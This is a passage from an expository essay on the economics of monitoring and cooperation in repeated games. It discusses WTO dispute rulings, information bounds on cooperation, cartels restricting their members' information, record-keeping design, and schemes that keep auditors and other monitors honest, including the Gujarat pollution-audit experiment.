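Outsiders have to do little in his model. A government that cheats both its partners already faces full punishment from both. An outsider's punishment matters only when a government cheats one partner and not the other, and it need only make this no more attractive than cheating both. Outsiders need to punish only when a strong country cheats a weak one, and if there are many outsiders, each one's share of the punishment becomes negligible. Punishing more than this minimum is wasteful if the monitor sometimes makes mistakes and outsiders lose slightly more by punishing than victims do.

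An accused government might refuse to cooperate with the investigation. In Maggi's model, any government can freely block the monitor, but the monitor can announce that it was blocked. All the other countries then punish the blocking as they would a violation against themselves. A government that plans to block therefore has nothing more to lose by cheating every other country, and the agreement already deters cheating on that scale. The countries can cooperate as fully as if blocking were impossible.

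This result fails if a government can withhold a document without anyone noticing. It also assumes that escaping punishment is all a government gains from blocking, which is often untrue of states and firms with secrets to protect.

### Could governments simply tell each other?

In both models the monitor passes on information, but governments can also communicate directly. Park observes that Maggi offers no theory of why a victim couldn't tell third countries itself. A referee raised a similar objection to Park's paper, noting that governments, unlike members of a price-fixing cartel, break no law by communicating.

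According to Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Olivier Compte and, independently, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima found in 1998 that sufficiently patient players who publicly report their private signals can come close to any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could guarantee itself alone. The reports are free and nobody can verify them, but a player has no reason to lie because its report never affects its own later payoff. The results require at least three players.

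Awaya and Krishna get honest reports even with only two players, by comparing what the players say. Their method works when the players' signals are closely correlated while both cooperate and less correlated when one cheats. Honest players' reports then usually match, but a cheat has trouble inventing a report that fits because it can no longer guess what its partner saw. A poor match makes punishment more likely. They prove that, for players with a given high level of patience, there are signals with which players can achieve more by talking than in any equilibrium without talk. They also note that talk adds nothing in the standard case where all players already see the same public signal. A trusted verdict and an exchange of reports can therefore be substitutes.

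Park replies that these schemes don't suit governments well. Under the 1998 results, a government might have to accuse a partner of a violation that did it no harm, and accusations strain diplomatic relations. The WTO's legal procedure, run mostly by experts, takes some of this burden off governments. Governments also rarely pay each other compensation. If they punish with tariffs instead, the accuser profits from the punishment at first, so it again has a reason to make false accusations.

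This argument depends on how governments behave, so it would weaken if they began to pay compensation regularly. In Park's model, comparing the two governments' reports can't make them credible, because the signals are independent and one report is no evidence of whether the other is true. Real governments may have more to compare, since both can see a worldwide fall in demand. Maggi's third countries plausibly have reason to want an impartial finding, because a country that claims to be a victim would like their support whether or not its complaint is justified.

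Political scientists had long argued that international institutions work largely by providing information, most famously Robert Keohane in *After Hegemony* (1984). In Davis and Li's summary of the book (*Shining Light on Regulatory Policies*, 2023), states want institutions because they expect to gain over time from sharing information, linking issues and following rules. Xinyuan Dai argued in 2002 that whether a treaty needs a central monitor depends on the victims of violations. If they can easily detect violations and their governments will take up the complaint, the treaty can rely on them instead. Park's model suggests a limit to this argument, since even a victim with good evidence may need a ruling before it can use that evidence well.

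### Do WTO disputes work like this?

The WTO typically limits retaliation in proportion to the violation, which resembles the mild, one-sided punishment in Park's model. But many disputes never produce a verdict. Park reports that only 130 of nearly 332 cases had reached a full panel by July 2005, while most of the others had been settled or were still in talks. Settlement terms are usually private, according to Johns and Pelc (2014), so other members may not learn what the two sides agreed.

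The evidence for Maggi's mechanism is weaker. He acknowledged in 1999 that WTO members had never imposed explicit multilateral sanctions. The nearest case he cites is from 1951, under the WTO's predecessor, when other members threatened severe measures after the United States illegally restricted dairy imports that came mostly from the Netherlands. Maggi argues that threats can work without being carried out, and that outsiders can punish subtly, for example by being less helpful in later negotiations. He also lists disputes in which a strong country gave way to a weak one. Brazil's 1961 complaint about British tariffs on bananas and Chile's 1979 complaint about European quotas on its apples both succeeded. He accepts that the meaning of these cases is debatable. As with the missing records of medieval boycotts, we can't tell from the absence of sanctions whether the threat exists.

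Variation between disputes is more informative. WTO members with an interest in a case can join it as third parties, and the political scientist Jeffrey Kucik's research summary for the Scholars Strategy Network reports that compliance is significantly less likely when more of them join. One might expect the opposite if fear of informed outsiders drove compliance. The analysis allows for the fact that only some disputes reach a ruling, but difficult cases may attract more third parties, and members that stay out can still read the result. Spilker (2012), studying disputes filed up to 2006, found that governments seemed to delay compliance longer when the potential damage to their reputations was greater. Both results count somewhat against the theory that publicity improves compliance, though neither shows that it makes compliance worse.

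Outsiders seem to learn from disputes. The WTO requires governments to announce new product standards and food safety rules that affect trade, and Davis and Li collected 78,683 of these notices from 135 countries. Countries that had joined a dispute about product standards as third parties later filed between 28.5% and 58.8% more notices on standards than similar countries that hadn't. The increase was about the same for food safety rules. This is good evidence that disputes change outsiders' own behavior, but it doesn't show that outsiders treat the violator any differently, which Maggi's model requires.

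Compliance also depends on what a ruling says. Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022), in *Legalization and Compliance*, examined Appellate Body decisions from 1995 to 2015 and found that governments took longer to comply, and less often complied on time, when a decision extended earlier precedents. They suggest that such decisions remove flexibility that governments had deliberately kept.

### Rulings without a working appeal

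The United States makes a similar complaint about the Appellate Body, accusing it of inventing obligations that members never accepted. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* describes how the Trump administration blocked the appointment of new judges and the Biden administration didn't reverse this. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case. Governments can still appeal, but nobody can decide the appeal, so a government that loses can stop a panel's ruling from taking effect by appealing it. By April 2025 members had done this to 32 rulings, according to a WTO count cited in the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*.

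The deadlock has continued through 2026. On 30 January a panel ruled that tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules by favouring domestic content, and the United States appealed to the empty tribunal (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). In November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. The WTO's account of that meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), also mentions talks on making panel rulings final. Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals, but the agreement binds only those that join.

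Panels still hear cases and publish their findings, so the WTO has kept more of its power to inform than its power to settle disputes. In Maggi's model this should be enough, because outsiders can still learn who broke the rules. Park's model requires more, because both governments must treat the ruling as the signal for when to punish and when to stop. If the loser can say that its appeal is still pending, a complainant that raises tariffs may look like the violator.

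A ruling without legal force may still help two governments reach a bargain. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles on 28 July 2026, and both countries have since asked the WTO to delay adopting it while they keep negotiating. It is harder to say whether governments comply less now than they did before 2019, because the disputes Spilker studied and the decisions Kucik and colleagues studied all date from the years when appeals still worked.

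## How accurate must a monitor be, and can it reveal too much?

A WTO panel's ruling can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it. Kandori showed that a more informative public signal enlarges the set of equilibrium payoffs. He used the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second by adding random noise.

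The two monitors in the earlier alarm example are related in this way. Suppressing 45% of the good monitor's alarms at random and adding an alarm in 4.5% of its periods without one would lower its detection probability from 90% to 50% and raise its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The result is the poor monitor, which no added noise could turn back into the good one.

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains why Kandori's result holds. Players with a better public signal can always agree to respond to a noisier version of it, so they can still do anything the worse signal allowed. This works as long as they can add the noise in public, for instance with a lottery that everyone sees.

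Many monitors can't be ranked this way. Suppose a vigilant monitor catches 95% of cheating but has a false-alarm rate of 20%, while a cautious one catches 50% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Neither is a noisier version of the other. By the formulas from the alarm example, the vigilant monitor needs a δ of 0.65 to sustain cooperation, and the cautious one needs 0.68. But patient parties who both suffer from every punishment can get an average payoff of 0.98 with the cautious monitor and only 0.73 with the vigilant one. Less patient parties therefore have more reason to accept false alarms.

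### A limit that holds however information is shared

Kandori's result ranks signals but doesn't tell the parties whether a signal is good enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The gain from deviating is how much more a player would get per period by cheating, averaged over the whole relationship, with less weight on later periods.

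Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. Each signal's change is expressed as a fraction of its probability without cheating, then squared. Detectability is the average of these squares, weighted by the probabilities without cheating. (Statisticians call this the χ²-divergence.) For example, if a signal reads "kept" or "broken" and is right 90% of the time, cheating lowers the probability of "kept" from 0.9 to 0.1, a fall of 89%, and raises the probability of "broken" from 0.1 to 0.9, a rise of 800%. Detectability is then 0.9 × 0.89² + 0.1 × 8², or 7.1. For a signal that is right 60% of the time, it is only 0.17.

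Payoff variance measures how far a player's payoffs spread around their average over the game. It matters because signals can deter cheating only if later payoffs depend on them, and if they do, noise in the signals makes those payoffs vary even when everyone is honest. If two parties cooperated in every period regardless of the signals, their payoffs would never vary, so the right-hand side would be zero and either party could cheat without consequence.

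The limit on temptation grows with the square root of δ/(1 − δ). This is a little surprising, because the future is worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the present, and in earlier bounds the limit grew in proportion to that ratio. But if players make a great deal depend on one period's signal, less can depend on the signals from other periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up the variation in later payoffs needed to deter cheating in every period, and show that the total can't exceed the variation in the payoffs players receive. With the other terms unchanged, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes δ/(1 − δ) eleven times as large but the limit on temptation only 3.3 times as large.

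To show that the bound holds no matter who sees the signals, they imagine a game in which the players see none of them and a neutral mediator sees them all, then privately recommends an action to each player. The mediator could imitate any other way of sharing the same information by working out what each player would have done with it. So publishing the signals or keeping them private can't achieve anything that the players couldn't achieve with the mediator's help. A monitor like Park's WTO, which adds no evidence of its own, can bring the parties closer to the bound but can't raise it.

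The proof assumes that every signal can appear whatever the players do, so no signal is conclusive evidence of cheating. Perfect monitoring fits this assumption only as an extreme case, in which detectability becomes infinite.

### How much cooperation do noisy signals allow?

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the bound to the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where a separate signal about each party is correct with probability π. Suppose the parties spend a share x of discounted time in mutual cooperation and the rest in mutual cheating.

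A party that always cheated would gain 1 in the cooperative periods and nothing in the others, so its average gain is x. Its behavior would differ from what the others expect only in the cooperative periods, so detectability is xD, where D = (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). This is the formula behind the figures of 7.1 and 0.17. The party's payoff is 1 for a share x of the time and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of x(1 − x). Squaring both sides of the bound gives

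x² ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × xD × x(1 − x).

If there is any cooperation at all, dividing by x² gives

1 − x ≥ (1 − δ)/(δD).

The table shows the smallest share of discounted time that the parties must spend in mutual cheating.

| Accuracy of the signals | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6% | 0.14% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 0.45% |
| 70% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 66.7% | 6.1% |

When δ is 0.9, this kind of cooperation is impossible if signals are right less than about 58% of the time. The bound doesn't guarantee that the parties can cooperate at that minimum accuracy.

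The parties may do much better by punishing one side at a time. Suppose one cheats while the other cooperates, instead of both cheating, and each is the victim equally often. Payoffs then move between 2 and −1, which creates more variance per unit of value lost. With 60% accurate signals and a δ of 0.9, the bound requires the parties to spend only 24% of the time away from mutual cooperation. They could keep up to 88% of the gains from cooperation, compared with 33% if they punish by both cheating. Fines do better still, because they vary the parties' payoffs without losing any value.

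Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. When there is a separate public signal about each party and no signal is too rare, the parties can reach almost any outcome that improves on the one-shot equilibrium if detectability is much larger than 1 − δ. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, the parties will do little better than if they met only once.

A monitor must produce more information as its membership keeps growing, or it will eventually fail to sustain cooperation. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that when errors about different members are independent, cooperation is impossible if the information the signals can carry per member is much smaller than the discount rate.

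### Why might a monitor delay its report?

A monitor chooses when to publish as well as what to look for. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares greater patience, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting. All three have the same effect when players observe each other perfectly. When monitoring is imperfect, greater patience always helps players cooperate, but if they are already patient, shorter periods and faster reporting always reduce the possibilities for cooperation.

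The poor monitor from the alarm example shows how delay can help. If it reports every period and both parties suffer from every punishment, they can average at most 0.89, as before. If it instead reports every second period, the parties can risk ending cooperation only when there were alarms in both periods. The same possible punishment then deters cheating in each of the two periods, so the parties suffer from false alarms half as often. At a δ of 0.99, they can average 0.94 by ending cooperation with 48% probability after a double alarm. At a δ of 0.9 this fails, because a party has less to lose if cooperation ends, and a double alarm is so unlikely that the threat wouldn't deter cheating even if every double alarm ended cooperation.

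The parties must not learn the first result early. If they knew that the first period had passed without an alarm, they would know that no punishment could follow, and both would cheat in the second period. This is why the example doesn't contradict Kandori. Players can imitate a noisier signal by agreeing to respond to a noisy version of the one they have, but they can't imitate a delay by agreeing to wait before responding, because each would still know when cheating was safe.

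Delay may matter less if the monitor reports on each party separately. Pearce and colleagues found that cooperation can collapse when players interact very frequently. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, point out that this finding applies to a single signal about both players and to equilibria in which both always act alike. Without those restrictions, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound doesn't tighten as interaction becomes more frequent.

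### Can a less sensitive signal be better?

In *Less is More*, Kandori and Obara (2003) describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the set of equilibrium payoffs expands as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' hidden actions, and eventually approaches full efficiency. They call this an observability paradox.

Kandori's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns players who respond only to public signals. Players can also use what they remember of their own actions, and Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, show that this sometimes lets them make better use of the same information. Suppose a public signal reveals a partner's cheating much more reliably in periods when the player has also cheated. The player could then cheat occasionally at random and respond only to the signals from those periods. An outsider who saw only the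 public signals couldn't tell which were the more reliable ones. Few real agreements seem likely to rely on anything so delicate, but the result means that Kandori's theorem can't support a general rule that more transparency is better.

### What cartels hide from their own members

Some real cartels have restricted the information their members received. Members of a cartel in isostatic graphite passed round a calculator on which each firm secretly entered its sales, so they all learned the total but not one another's figures. In cartels for plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene, the firms sent their figures to a trusted third party, which returned only totals. These cartels were plainly illegal anyway, so the firms weren't hiding the figures to comply with the law.

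In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that detailed figures would have helped members cheat. More information makes cheating easier to detect and can help firms set the best joint price, but it also helps each firm choose when and how to cheat. Their model isolates this last effect. Each firm has a home market and promises to stay out of the others. It always notices if a rival enters its home market, and it can set its own price without knowing anything about foreign markets. Under these and some further assumptions, firms with more precise information about their competitors must be more patient to sustain the cartel.

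They work through an example in which demand in each market is either strong (4) or weak (3), selling abroad costs 1 per unit, and demand has a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. The home firm charges 1.95 after strong demand and 1.55 after weak demand. An invader that doesn't know which markets are strong does best by charging just under 1.55, for an expected profit of 1.07 per market. If it has seen every firm's sales, it can charge just under the home firm's price in each market and make 1.35. This information raises the profit from cheating by about a quarter without making cheating any easier to detect.

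Kandori's argument fails here because a firm that learns something useful about a foreign market can't credibly promise to use only a noisy version of it. The assumptions also leave out the usual benefits of information. When Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for invasions that are hard to detect, an intermediate level of transparency can be best. They found that dividing up markets was correlated with sharing only coarse figures across real cartels, but they call this evidence weak.

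*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, provides closer evidence from a bidding cartel. When the cartel worried about defection, it hid the planned winning bid from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid and might still lose the auction.

Full knowledge of past conduct can do harm even when market conditions don't change. In *On the Equilibrium Payoff Set in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2014) give an example in which two players can earn more with imperfect private signals than with perfect monitoring and a mediator's help. One player will cooperate at a certain point only if he doesn't know exactly what has just happened. But the players in this example are very impatient, with a discount factor of only 1/6. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in two-player games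 whose payoffs don't change over time, perfect monitoring with a mediator is at least as good as any private signals once the players are moderately patient. For patient parties, the more serious danger is probably a monitor that reveals when cheating would be most profitable, as the cartels' detailed sales figures would have done.

### What should a record show?

When traders keep changing partners, a monitor must also decide which past actions to record. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) models a large population in which each person sees a small random sample of a new partner's past actions. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, except that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1 + g and the victim gets −l. A few people follow a fixed behavior whether or not it serves their interests, and their presence is enough to destroy cooperation based on contagion.

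The table shows when full cooperation can be an equilibrium if people see at least two past interactions, leaving aside borderline cases.

| What the record shows | When cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | g < l |
| Whether each interaction was free of cheating on both sides | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| What both sides did | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only where the other side cooperated | In every prisoner's dilemma they consider |

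Suppose that g is 2.5 and l is 3. People can then sustain cooperation if the record shows only the partner's own actions, but not if it shows what both sides did. With these payoffs, people must punish observed cheating more than half the time to deter it. So if the fuller record shows that Bob cheated someone who cooperated, he was probably an ordinary person punishing his partner for cheating that appeared on the partner's record. Bob therefore looks less dangerous than someone who cheated a partner who also cheated, and people have too little reason to punish others for cheating cooperators, which is the behavior they need to deter.

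A record that shows only whether something went wrong fails at the same point for a different reason. Each act of cheating marks both the cheater and the victim. If each mark leads to further cheating more than half the time, one incident causes more than one new incident on average, and cheating spreads.

Showing only the partner's own past actions fails to sustain cooperation when g is larger than l, because people gain more by cheating a partner who is likely to cooperate. People are therefore more tempted to cheat a partner with a clean record, and they may treat someone with a bad record better than an honest person.

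The best record leaves out what people did to partners who cheated, so nobody damages their own record by punishing a cheat. The law merchant's list also left out such actions, since only an honest trader could win a judgment. The monitor still has to find out what both sides did to decide what to leave out, so it must collect more than it publishes.

Monitors can't sustain cooperation if people can remove their own bad entries. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models a community whose members can erase any signal about their past actions. Partners see the signals that remain, but not how many times someone has played or when each signal arose. The motivating example is Yelp, where restaurants sometimes bribe customers to delete bad reviews. Pei also cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey showed that many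 more buyers were dissatisfied.

Pei proves that members who stay long enough will almost never cooperate, even if they are very patient. Since they can always keep their current record by erasing the latest signal, their prospects never get worse. The community can therefore motivate them only by improving their prospects each time they cooperate, and it can't do this forever. Once they have the best possible record, they have no reason to cooperate again. If people stay for a long time, either most of them reach this point or they rarely cooperate before then.

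Some cooperation can survive at intermediate lifespans if people give up less by cooperating with a cheater than with a cooperator. Senior members are those who have cooperated at least once, and they now cheat everyone. Newcomers cooperate with them because they expect to become senior too. If people stay too long, there are too many seniors and too few newcomers for seniority to be worth having.

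Charging a small fee for erasing an entry doesn't change the main result. The law merchant's list doesn't have this problem because a trader can clear an entry only by paying a judgment large enough to remove the gain from cheating. Publishing the total number of interactions next to the remaining ratings might also solve it, though Pei's theorem doesn't cover that case. Partners could then see how many ratings were missing and treat each missing rating as a bad one, much as countries in Maggi's model treat a blocked investigation as a violation.

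## What keeps the monitor honest?

A restaurant that bribes a customer to delete a bad review corrupts one entry in a record. Corrupting the record keeper would do far more damage, but most of the models so far assume this can't happen. In these models, the law merchant always judges correctly, and Park's WTO has no stake in the tariffs it rules on. Real monitors can extort money, take bribes or skip the work, and many get their income from the people they are supposed to watch.

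### A record keeper who demands bribes

Milgrom and colleagues extend their model to let the law merchant extort honest traders. Before a trader with a clean record makes his query, the law merchant may demand a bribe and threaten to report falsely that the trader has an unpaid judgment. In this version the law merchant always carries out the threat, so the trader can't count on him to be bluffing. The trader also can't tell anyone else what happened, so the law merchant has no public reputation to lose.

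In this equilibrium, all traders expect that in every later period, anyone who pays once will face a demand for everything he could make. A trader who pays therefore has no reason to stay honest, so he cheats his current partner, ignores the judgment against him and never profits from trade again. A trader who refuses to pay makes no query, loses one period's trade and then carries on as before.

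If the bribe is B, paying it brings α − Q − B now and nothing afterwards. Refusing brings nothing now and 1 − Q in every later period. The trader will refuse even the smallest bribe if

α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

In Theorem 4 of the paper, the same condition takes the form α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). If this and the condition in Theorem 3 both hold, the law merchant has no reason to ask for a bribe, because the trader would respond by staying away for that period and the law merchant would lose his fee.

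This condition is harder to satisfy than the one in Theorem 3, which only required future trade to be worth at least α − 1 to deter cheating. None of the paper's three numerical examples meets it. In the one where cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, future trade is worth 6.03 but α − Q is 6.67. A trader who faced a demand for 0.5 would do better to pay it, cheat his partner and give up trading. To resist extortion, the three examples would need discount factors of 0.75, 0.83 and 0.91 instead of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.90. Even then, the theorem shows only that an honest equilibrium exists, and traders might end up in a different one.

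Milgrom and colleagues admit that bribes from real cheaters look harder to deter. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the law merchant to hide it, cheat a new partner and ignore the next judgment too. He would gain α − Q, which he could share with the law merchant. In the same example, this gain is ten times what the two traders together spend on queries. Unlike extortion, which the victim wants to refuse, the bribe benefits both parties to it. The partner who loses can't tell a repeat offender with a hidden record from someone cheating for the first time. The paper offers no solution.

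### Paying a monitor to look

A monitor who can't be bribed may still not bother to check for cheating. If the threat of exposure works, there is little cheating to find, so a monitor who reports no violations without checking will nearly always be right. A fixed salary gives him no reason to check, and paying him a bonus for each violation he reports would tempt him to invent some.

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) proposes a way to keep a monitor honest. A restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. Now and then she secretly takes some money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

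In the general version, a principal occasionally gives a worker a secret instruction to shirk and pays the monitor for reports that match it. The monitor can't tell whether shirking was ordered, so he will also report shirking that wasn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking costs the monitor 1 per period and that the principal plants a violation in a random 5% of periods. If the monitor earns a reward only when he catches a planted violation, looking brings in 5% of the reward per period on average, so the reward must be at least 20 to cover his cost. But he could earn just as many rewards without looking by reporting a violation every period. A penalty for false reports would fall on him in 95% of periods if he did this, so it must be at least about 1.05 to offset the 1 per period that he saves by not looking.

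Rahman uses a second reward instead of a penalty. With the same numbers, the monitor gets 20 for catching a planted violation and 1.05 for correctly reporting none. Always giving the same answer earns him 1 per period on average, whichever answer he gives. Looking earns him 2 and costs him 1, so he is no worse off doing the job. This scheme costs the principal twice as much as the one with a penalty, but it also works for monitors who couldn't pay a penalty.

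The reward has to grow as planted violations become rarer. It is 100 when violations are planted 1% of the time, and 200 if the monitor also misses half of them when he looks. Planting more violations reduces output because the worker produces nothing while he shirks, although Rahman notes that a harmless test can avoid this loss.

Many organisations already test their monitors with staged cases. The US airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on its inspectors' X-ray screens. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers.

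The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor when a violation is a test. In the illustration, a tip-off would be worth up to 20 to the monitor because it would save him about 20 periods of looking. Rahman points out that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, and he gives a version of the payments under which the worker has no reason to pass on his instructions honestly. But with only one worker, nothing can stop the monitor from buying the secret.

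### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

A monitor who looks carefully may still hide what he finds if his income depends on the people he monitors. Suppose an auditor has several equally valuable clients. If the auditor reports a client for a violation, that client hires someone else the next year. If the auditor hides the violation, the regulator finds out with probability q and takes away the auditor's licence, so the auditor loses every client.

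Let k be the number of clients with nothing to hide. An auditor that reports every violation keeps k clients. If it hides one violation, it keeps k + 1 clients with probability 1 − q and none otherwise. Honesty is at least as profitable if k ≥ (1 − q)(k + 1), which simplifies to

q ≥ 1/(k + 1).

An auditor with 14 clean clients will report a violation by a fifteenth client if the chance that a lie would be discovered is at least 1 in 15. With four clean clients, the chance has to be at least 1 in 5, and with none, discovery must be certain. So the auditor's dependence on its clients does the most harm where violations are common, which is also where audits matter most. Making the auditor more patient doesn't help, because the client and the licence both bring in future income.

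From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm that they chose and paid themselves. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the required measurements cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

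Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, and a random half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
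- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose ones that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

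The new rules made the reports much more truthful. The table shows the share of readings above the legal limit for all pollutants combined, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| According to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the back-checks' | 35% | 86% |

In terms of the alarm example, the reform raised the detection probability from roughly a third to more than four fifths, largely without better auditors or equipment. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules.

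Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, and with higher fees alone, they would probably have just kept the extra money.

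About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

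The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The auditors could not punish anyone, so their reports changed behavior only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

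### Informants who can be punished

Sometimes the only people who know about a violation are people the violator can retaliate against. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) cites Ensminger's account of a World Bank programme in Kenya, where local communities kept quiet about serious corruption for fear of losing access to later projects.

In one model, an official decides whether to be corrupt, and an informant who sees this can tell an investigator. The official doesn't see the message, but he does see whether an investigation follows. If the investigator acts only on complaints, the official knows from any investigation that the informant talked. He can therefore keep the informant quiet by threatening severe retaliation if there is an investigation. Since no investigation follows, he never has to carry out the threat.

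An official can keep an informant quiet by threatening to retaliate after any investigation. The investigator can prevent this by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. The official then has to carry out his threat now and then even though the informant kept quiet, and retaliating hurts him too.

In one of their examples, corruption earns the official 5, and an investigation costs him 10 if he is corrupt. Retaliation costs him 20 times as much as it hurts the informant. By their formulas, the best policy is to investigate half of all complaints and about 5.2% of cases without a complaint. If the official lets the informant complain, he expects to lose 5. To silence the informant, he would have to threaten harm of about 4.3, and carrying out the threat would cost him 87. He would lose that and the 10 from the investigation 5.2% of the time, so his expected loss is again 5, and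 he gains nothing from corruption in either case.

The investigator ignores half the complaints because, if he acted on all of them, he would have to double the rate of random investigations to give informants the same cover. In equilibrium, random investigations fall on honest officials, so it is less wasteful to act on fewer complaints and run fewer random investigations.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that any rate of complaints under a single policy is consistent with any level of corruption, since few complaints could mean that informants are content or that they are terrified. The investigator can learn more by comparing policies. If he raises the rates of investigation with and without a complaint in the same proportion, complaints are as well hidden as before, so any change in what informants report must come from a change in how officials behave. Chassang and Padró i Miquel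 therefore advise him to start with enough random investigations that people are willing to complain, and then to increase both rates in proportion.

The cover also protects people who make false complaints out of malice. If investigations burden honest officials, more investigations can make honesty less attractive and increase corruption.

### Who stands above the monitor?

Most of these remedies need an authority above the monitor. Somebody has to stop plants from choosing their own auditors, find the money to pay the auditors, order the planted violations, keep them secret and hand out the rewards. Rahman explains why neither the monitor nor the worker could fill this role in his example. A monitor who paid the worker with his own money would never confirm that the worker had earned the payment. A worker in charge would ignore his own instruction to shirk so that he didn't have to pay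 the monitor for noticing.

The defence against extortion is the exception, since it requires only that traders refuse to pay and stop using the monitor for a while. It works when the monitor depends on fees from traders who can go elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent bribes that both sides want.

States have no authority above them to keep the monitor honest, but they can agree on rules for it before anyone knows who will be accused. They can pay for the monitor in fixed shares and choose inspectors by lottery, so that a lenient inspector can't expect more work from the state he favoured. They can also agree on a number of random inspections each year, which would make it harder to tell whether an informant had prompted a particular visit. Like the rest of the agreement, these rules have to be self-enforcing, because if a state withholds its share of the money or turns an inspector away, the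 monitor can only announce it.

States with good intelligence services can do the back-checks themselves. Unlike Gujarat's engineering colleges, these states have a stake in the result and may lie about what they find. But the accused state wants to expose false alarms and its rivals want to expose missed violations, so a monitor whose evidence both sides can test risks being caught whichever side it favours.

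Planted violations are the hardest remedy to copy in international inspections. A state that planted them on its own territory could claim that any real violation inspectors found was a test. To prevent this, it would have to give a sealed record of each test beforehand to someone the other states trusted to keep it secret from the inspectors.

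## Do people cooperate more when a monitor informs them?

Even an honest monitor can only make cooperation possible, because permanent cheating remains an equilibrium. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will reach. Economists have studied that question in laboratory experiments, mostly with university students who play for small amounts of money.

An experiment can't run forever, so after each round a computer randomly determines whether there will be another. The chance of another round serves as δ. Students usually play several games in a session so they have time to learn. The computer also produces any records or signals, so these experiments test how people use a monitor's reports but can't test whether the monitor is honest.

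### Strangers with and without records

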